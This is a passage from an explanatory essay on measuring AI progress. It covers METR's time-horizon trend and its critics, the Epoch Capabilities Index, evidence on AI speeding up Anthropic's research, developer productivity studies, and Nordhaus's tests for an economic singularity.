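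If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in one year and 100-fold in two. With the original doubling time of 7 months, it grows about 3.3-fold in one year and 11-fold in two. Both rates are much faster than Moore's law, but Moore's law describes a count of components, while the horizon depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and what success rate it required. Critics have challenged all three choices.

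### Unrealistic tasks

The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too tidy to represent real work. METR's researchers had listed most of the ways the tasks differ from it: a program can score every solution, few tasks have penalties for a single mistake, no other people or AI agents interfere, resources are seldom scarce, and the environment changes only when the model acts on it. They also rated the tasks for "messiness", and on the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

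The messiness result shows that models were less capable on realistic tasks, but not that their capability grew more slowly on them. The result is also old, since the newest model in the original study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

Defenders of the time-horizon measure also point to other fields, where METR found similar trends. Witkin replies in Transformer that many of the human completion times in those fields are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, that the tasks are just as tidy as the original ones, and that AI companies train their models hard for all of these tests. If the errors have common causes, the similar trends support the measure less than they seem to. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other's time-horizon scores, which gives them a motive to train for the tests.

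How long a task takes a person predicts AI success better in some fields than in others. Nguyen and Fithian find that it predicts success well on METR's software tasks, but they cite METR's finding that it was a poor predictor for questions about videos. A 2026 study by another group found that it was also a poor predictor across a broad range of paid work. A horizon of a working week in software therefore doesn't imply the same horizon in other jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that even in software and AI research, models manage much shorter tasks in real use.

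Models may also have seen some of the answers. According to Witkin, about a third of HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, has public solutions, which are probably in the models' training data. But Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in their May 2025 critique *The latest AI scaling graph*, described most of the problems as unpublished and of high quality. Memorized answers would raise every horizon somewhat, and would exaggerate the growth rate if newer models had memorized more of them.

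### Few human testers

Witkin's more serious criticism concerns the people METR timed to measure how long the tasks take humans. METR used 286 successful attempts for those 97 tasks, or about three per task. It found the engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, at $50 to $100, which Witkin thinks rewarded them for working slowly.

The bonuses, by contrast, rewarded speed. The fastest engineer on a task received an extra payment equal to the hourly rate times everyone's average time. At $80 an hour and an average of five hours, the bonus would be $400, so an engineer who dawdled for an hour would gain $80 but risk losing $400. Engineers who had no chance of being fastest had less reason to hurry, so the hourly pay may still have lengthened some of the times.

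Larger samples would be expensive. Four engineers working for a week on one 40-hour task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 at METR's rates before bonuses, and some of them would fail the task. In the January revision, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, so the newest horizons depend more on estimates than earlier ones do.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the growth rate. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, which moves the line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference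 between two engineers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If an engineer gives up after five hours, the task takes that engineer more than five hours, but an average of only the successful attempts ignores this. In this respect, METR's method seems to understate models' abilities, whereas its critics suspect that it overstates them.

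At the current rate of growth, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by just over four months. This is a strong defence of the trend, but it fails if the error changes with task length. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to better engineers, which the available data can't test. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary engineer, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the measured one.

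### The 50% bar

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, objects to the 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from May 2026, he responds to a forecaster's worry that Claude Mythos had "broken" the chart with a horizon of 16 hours. He writes that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at the 50% level, and that requiring 80% or 95% success would have left plenty of room. In his view, the main weakness of such models is unreliability, which a 50% threshold doesn't address.

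The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. On a curve with a β of 0.7, as in the earlier example, the 99% horizon is about a ninety-fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of 25 minutes. If β stays the same as models improve, every horizon doubles at the same rate, and requiring a higher success rate only delays when models reach a given horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay relative to the 50% horizon would be about seven months for 80% success and two years for 99%. Witkin acknowledges that METR's published 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate to its 50% ones.

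This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A curve with two constants can't fit the top and the bottom of the success range separately, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, as METR conceded in January 2026. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it got no worse at anything. Marcus is right that nobody has shown the trend for 95% or 99% success.

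Using a fixed success rate for tasks of every length may also understate progress. People fail more often as tasks get longer, so a model that has to succeed half the time on week-long tasks may face a stricter standard than the engineers did. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore favors comparing models with people at each task length. On that basis, it forecast that models would match people on such software tasks in early 2026, and stronger engineers in late 2026.

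### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's chart treats a jump from 3 minutes to 30 as the same gain in ability as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by estimating how difficult each task was for 26 AI models and comparing that with how long the task takes humans. They did not assume the relationship was a straight line. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, but the next tenfold step, to 5 hours, is much harder.

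They tested the new curve on tasks they had not used to fit it. It predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures, and most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the corrected horizon lies outside METR's 95% interval.

This casts more doubt on minutes as a unit than on the exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. They also calculated an ability score for each model directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's straight-line method seems to have measured ability well, at least on these tasks, but converted some of it into minutes incorrectly.

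For tasks longer than a day, the relation between time and difficulty is unknown. It could flatten again, in which case horizons would grow quickly with little gain in ability, or it could steepen. A straight-line fit would not reveal the change. The same risk affects *BRIDGE* (2026), which fits a straight line to difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, then uses it to estimate human times for benchmarks where nobody timed people.

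### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids human time altogether. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale by item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The standard formula for the expected score is:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer fits all these numbers at once to match the known scores as closely as possible.

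The method works because some models have scores on more than one benchmark. Suppose that a is 1 for two benchmarks. An old model scores 50% on the easier one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easier benchmark, which puts it 2 units above the old model, and 27% on the harder one, which puts the harder benchmark 1 unit above the newer model. The newest model has a score only on the harder benchmark, 73%. This puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and so 4 units above the old model, although the two models have no benchmark in common. The newest model would score about 98% on the easier benchmark, too close to 100% to distinguish it from a better model.

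Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

The ECI's zero and the size of its unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so a point has no meaning outside the index. A model with a score of 150 can't be called 50% more capable than one with 100. But ratios between rates stay the same if the zero or unit changes, so it makes sense to say that the frontier has risen 2.3 times as fast as the models without reasoning. This ratio compares two kinds of model and is not simply a measure of how much all progress accelerated.

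Straight-line growth in the ECI and exponential growth in METR's time horizon can describe the same progress, because the time horizon also follows a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

Both measures show faster growth in recent years. Epoch AI's result partly confirms METR's because it draws on many more tests, but the two are not independent. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training. The measures diverged on Claude Mythos, which nearly exhausted METR's tasks but, according to Marcus, was not far off the ECI's trend. Its apparent leap may have been partly specific to software, or partly due to METR's having too few hard tasks.

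### Work that a program cannot grade

In both programming and mathematics, a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a problem many times and strengthen whatever led to success, so automatic checks allow almost unlimited practice. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to judge, as in choosing a new research direction. Most benchmarks also use automatic checks, so they concentrate on the kind of work in which models improve fastest.

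In its November update, METR added tasks that require judgment and are relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes two of them. In the first, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR concludes that models still lag behind experts in judgment when feedback is slow or unclear.

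Models are improving at this work too. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. No one can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. More data will come slowly because experts have to judge each design by hand, and they may disagree. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

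## Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

Models have improved fastest at programming and mathematics, which are a large part of the work of building new models. If AI speeds up that work, past growth rates become a poor guide to future ones, because extrapolation assumes that the causes of growth will stay equally strong. When AI does part of the research, the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is, so a rate measured while models could contribute little may be far too low once they contribute a lot.

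### A simple model of feedback

Let A be the amount of research that AI systems can do on a fixed stock of computers. In the simplest version of a model that economists use for research, A grows at the rate

g = k·R/A^β

Here R is total research effort, k is a constant, and β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. If β is 0.5, for example, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth that the same effort produces.

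As long as people do all the research, R doesn't depend on A. A staff of constant size then makes slower and slower progress, and growth stays steady only if the staff keeps growing. If AI does all the research, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1 − β). Everything now depends on whether β is above or below 1. Each doubling of A doubles the research effort but makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard, so the doubling time changes by a factor of 2^(β − 1). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

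| β | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | Runaway growth |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | Growth that fades |

With a β of 0.5, infinitely many doublings would, on paper, fit into 41 months.

In practice, people still do some of the work and research also needs computers for experiments, so doubling A less than doubles the effective research effort. If that effort is proportional to A^λ, with λ below 1, growth runs away only if β is less than λ.

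A single acceleration can't show which case applies, because progress speeds up when AI goes from doing almost no research to doing a substantial part of it, even if β is well above 1. Only a growth rate that keeps rising would point to runaway growth.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with its staff. The data covered test scores, training compute, staff numbers, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. It also covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October.

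METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's estimate depends on which models it includes. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's number is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave METR results from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the drop is that Anthropic's early scores were unusually low, which would exaggerate the later change in its growth. Another possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

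The philosopher Toby Ord has a different objection, which Luisa Rodriguez reports in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because one unusually large run can cause a jump in a short series of scores without changing the long-term growth of compute. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but Anthropic redacted most of the other reasons.

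METR judges from all the evidence that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Ord's estimate falls within this range. METR's judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. The index may exaggerate the gain in messier work, but it can also miss progress. Rodriguez notes, for example, that scores in mathematics have hardly accelerated, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

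### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's progress has gone from 1 to 2 units a year, AI contributes 0.8 of the added unit. Without AI, Anthropic would then progress by 1.2 units a year, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The case that AI caused the acceleration rests partly on ruling out other causes. Anthropic uses more and more computing power, but that use would have to grow faster than before to explain a faster rise in scores, and METR found no such increase. According to Rodriguez, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not easily explain why it has lasted a year. The timing also fits, because progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

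The timing is less convincing for the first few months. Anthropic's code output per person was only about 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. Models released in late 2025 also relied heavily on research done before the new tools existed. METR acknowledges this and thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part at first.

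AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. One researcher described colleagues finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. METR nevertheless concludes that AI working on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

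### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can still examine the analysis of test scores. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced after trying a partial check with public data. However, outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80% or why it expects no major obstacle in the coming year.

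Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but adds it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

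METR's independence gives its judgment some weight. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose this access if it criticizes redactions.

Small differences in the estimate can have practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. By that point, the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development. Its August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR considered it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold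 (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide for a statistical test to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In November, Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold, citing the overall pace of progress and what it expects from future models.

### Reported and measured productivity

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the test scores imply. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and making one employee faster doesn't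 speed up the whole company by the same factor.

METR has particular reason to distrust such answers. In the first half of 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The models of early 2025 are now long out of date. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI than without it (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers needed 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. Even a 38% reduction would mean working only about 1.6 times as fast.

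METR believes that these results probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that AI would help most were missing. Many developers refused to do half their work without AI, particularly after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how long each task took. As tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them, which will make this kind of trial harder to run.

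Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's own judgment. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The medians for three questions about value were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people take on tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display in an hour instead of days, but the display may add little to the project.

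The value figures may still be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

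None of this directly refutes the employees' 12-fold estimate, because no trial has covered those people or those models. But the pattern suggests that AI increases their speed much more than it increases their contribution to research.

### From more code to faster research

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR starts from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors added per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

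Suppose researchers used to spend a share s of their time on coding. If their code output grows by a factor of M and their other work stays the same, a standard economic formula gives an overall productivity gain of a factor of M^s. For researchers who spent half their time on coding, producing eight times as much code would make them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

Kwa shows that the gain in productivity hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments. This is because the growth in code already reflects how researchers chose to divide their time. If code is a poor substitute, they would have moved most of their time to other work, so they must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. The time saved still makes them 2.75 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, they would spend 83% of their time on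 it and need to code only about five times as fast, which makes them 2.91 times as productive.

The quality of the code is a more serious uncertainty. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.8 times as long, a value near the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. A further adjustment for AI's smaller effect on the most important code gives an estimate that researchers are about 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's best guess, which other METR staff dispute, is a gain of about 2.5-fold from coding alone.

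### The case for bottlenecks

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggests that the pace of AI research is roughly proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is the effective labor of researchers and C is computing power. By this formula, if computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up the work only 1.8-fold. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain in labor, and even a true 12-fold gain would speed up the work less than fourfold.

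By this formula, METR's estimate that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast implies that researchers are about 2.5 times as productive, which matches Kwa's best guess. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because Greenblatt's exponents are rough and Kwa's data end several months before METR's assessment.

Work other than coding sets another limit. If coding takes up half of a project's time and the other half can't go any faster, even infinitely fast coding only doubles the overall speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the bottleneck, according to the news site The Decoder. But researchers produced eight times as much code as before. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, they would have had no reason to more than double their output, so either the proportions are flexible or much of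 the code has little value.

A third limit is that discoveries become harder to make. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), with Moore's law as their leading example. Chip density kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but each doubling took 18 times as much research effort by the end as at the start. Across the American economy, they found that the output of a given research effort halves about every 13 years.

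These results don't rule out runaway growth. Over those 43 years density doubled about 21 times, while the effort needed for each doubling itself doubled only about four times. In the feedback model this gives a β of about 0.2, far below 1. If better chips had done the research behind still better chips, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. For the whole economy, the same calculation gives a β of about 3, and growth would fade. An outsider would need to compare research effort with the resulting efficiency gains to learn which case AI research resembles, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

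METR had thought a marked acceleration was unlikely because of diminishing returns and dependence on computing power. After seeing the internal data, it reported no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It is not confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

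METR's finding is consistent with a wide range of forecasts. Suppose that Anthropic's index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and now rises 20. Over the next two years, the index would gain 20 points if the rate fell back to 10 immediately, 40 if the rate stayed at 20, and about 87 if the rate grew continuously, doubling every year.

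## Evidence from everyday work and the economy

Models that complete increasingly long test tasks may still change ordinary work slowly. Evidence on this comes from AI companies' records of how their models perform on real tasks and from statistics on output, wages and jobs.

### How long the tasks are in real use

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), by the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. On METR's tasks, the 80% time horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. In real work, AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

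Naam extends METR's trend to newer models using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's sample, the 80% horizon doubled for about every five extra points on the index. The projected horizons are roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real ones. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

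METR timed people on many of its tasks to measure their length, whereas OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. An AI system judged whether the coding agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

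The November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for agents working alone. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These four numbers allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. Placing the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and drawing METR's logistic curve through them gives:

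| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the time horizon on real tasks grew 2.6-fold in seven months, compared with almost fourfold on METR's latest trend. At 80% success, it hardly grew, because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve relating success to task length. Neither group came near 80% success, so the 80% estimate is much less reliable than the 50% estimate. Naam is right that real tasks are shorter, but the slowdown he reports depends heavily on the success rate he chose.

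Changes in what people delegate may also explain part of the improvement, OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If researchers learn which tasks agents do badly and stop delegating them, the success rate rises without any gain in ability. But the success rate understates the gain if researchers start delegating harder tasks of the same length.

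Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

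### Replies from the benchmarks' defenders

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project. METR never meant its task lengths to describe experts working on their own projects, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing his gaps of 33 and 41 by ten leaves factors of about three and four, equal to six to seven months of growth at METR's current rate. Because tenfold is the top of the range, the true remaining gaps are probably larger.

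METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. It defends the trend by arguing that horizons grow at similar rates across fields. But the study that found this, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), also relied on benchmarks, so it can't show whether performance in real use improves as quickly.

Anson Ho (2025) notes in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that models could already do test tasks of roughly an hour, and most emails take less than that, yet billions of people still wrote their own. Part of the explanation is that jobs don't divide neatly into separate tasks. Someone may be able to write an email in five minutes only because they spent a year learning what the recipient cares about. Lee points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues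 may disagree about whether the result is good.

The team behind AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, tested such work directly. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their research questions. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to answer them. The researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the researchers but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the researchers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents'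 logs show failures of judgment that automatic scoring would probably miss.

Evidence on whole companies is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. METR, by contrast, estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. The analysis does not establish how much AI itself contributed.

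### What has grown quickly

People are using AI much more, but usage is a poor measure of results. At OpenAI, agents' running time per researcher grew 11-fold from May to October 2026, according to Infobae. The median researcher's daily use, valued at customer prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks grew more slowly, taking seven months to double.

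AI use has also spread quickly among the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, but unevenly. In some countries more than half the population uses it, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

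Revenue has grown about as fast as some of the technical measures. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, revenue doubled about every seven months, the same as the original doubling time of METR's horizon.

### What has moved little

These sums are still small relative to the whole economy. Revenue of $20 billion a year is less than 0.1% of American output, which is about $30 trillion. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, output grew 2.9% in 2023 and 2.8% in 2024, not far above the average of the 2010s. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour grew 1.8% a year from late 2019 to mid-2025, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but slower than the 2.1% average since 1947. These figures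 end before agents could work alone for many hours, so they can't rule out a later effect.

AI use can be widespread without having a visible effect on the economy. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American adults in 2024. About 40% used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, the total saving is 0.1% to 0.9% of all working time. Statisticians could hardly distinguish a gain of that size from ordinary year-to-year variation.

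Productivity statistics have also lagged behind technology before. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth then rose from about 1.5% a year to almost 3% in the decade after 1995. Anyone who had expected faster chips to affect the economy quickly was wrong by a decade or more, though the weak figures of the 1980s did not mean that computers were useless.

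Employment shows a similar pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no effect on overall employment, but some evidence of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The American unemployment rate rose from 3.6% in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to about 4.5% three years later, but higher interest rates alone could explain a rise of that size.

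Software development is the clearest measured case. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined the records of ADP, a large American payroll company, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had kept growing. Cutbacks at technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic could produce the same pattern, but employment of young workers also fell in other occupations exposed to AI, and the result held when the economists excluded technology companies. If AI is the cause, it substantially affected one group of workers while total employment barely changed.

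### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) asked which signs in national statistics would precede a singularity, a point after which rapid progress in computing makes the whole economy grow faster and faster. In his model, whether this happens depends on how well computers and other capital can replace conventional inputs such as labor.

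Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for output Y from capital K and labor L, with equal weights, is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose that capital, labor and output all start at 1, and capital then grows 100-fold while labor stays the same. If σ is 2, so that machines replace people easily, output grows about 30-fold and capital's share of income rises from 50% to 91%. The economy can then reinvest its extra output in more machines, which raises output further. If σ is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, no matter how much more capital is added, and capital's share falls to 1%. Scarce labor limits production and earns nearly all the income.

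Nordhaus therefore looked for six signs on the production side. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists them:

| Expected sign | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Rising, but very slowly |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an accelerating rate | No acceleration |
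| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was not rising rapidly |
| Computers and software make up more of the capital stock | Rising, but slowly |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Four of the six signs were absent. The economist Robin Hanson explains in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the other two implied growth would not exceed 20% a year for at least a century. He adds that Nordhaus's best estimate of σ was below 1, which would prevent this kind of takeoff.

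Nordhaus also considered what people buy. If computing gets cheaper but people spend a shrinking share of their income on it, slow-growing industries come to dominate the economy and hold back its growth. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* makes this point by saying that "we cannot eat smartphone apps". A commenter on the forum summary counts this as a seventh test and concludes that five failed.

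The tests are useful for checking the claim that a takeoff had already begun, but they would give little early warning of one. An industry that makes up 0.1% of the economy and triples every year reaches 1% after about two years and 10% after about four. For the first two years or so, its growth would be almost invisible in national statistics. The forum commenter also objects that Nordhaus used a fairly short run of data and a model with strong assumptions about technology.

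Nordhaus published the final version of the paper in 2021, before ChatGPT. He also released the data and code, so anyone could rerun the tests, but nobody seems to have published a version with recent figures. Some results might differ, because heavy spending on AI chips and data centres has probably increased computers' share of the capital stock. But productivity growth to mid-2025 was still below its postwar average.

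### AI as normal technology

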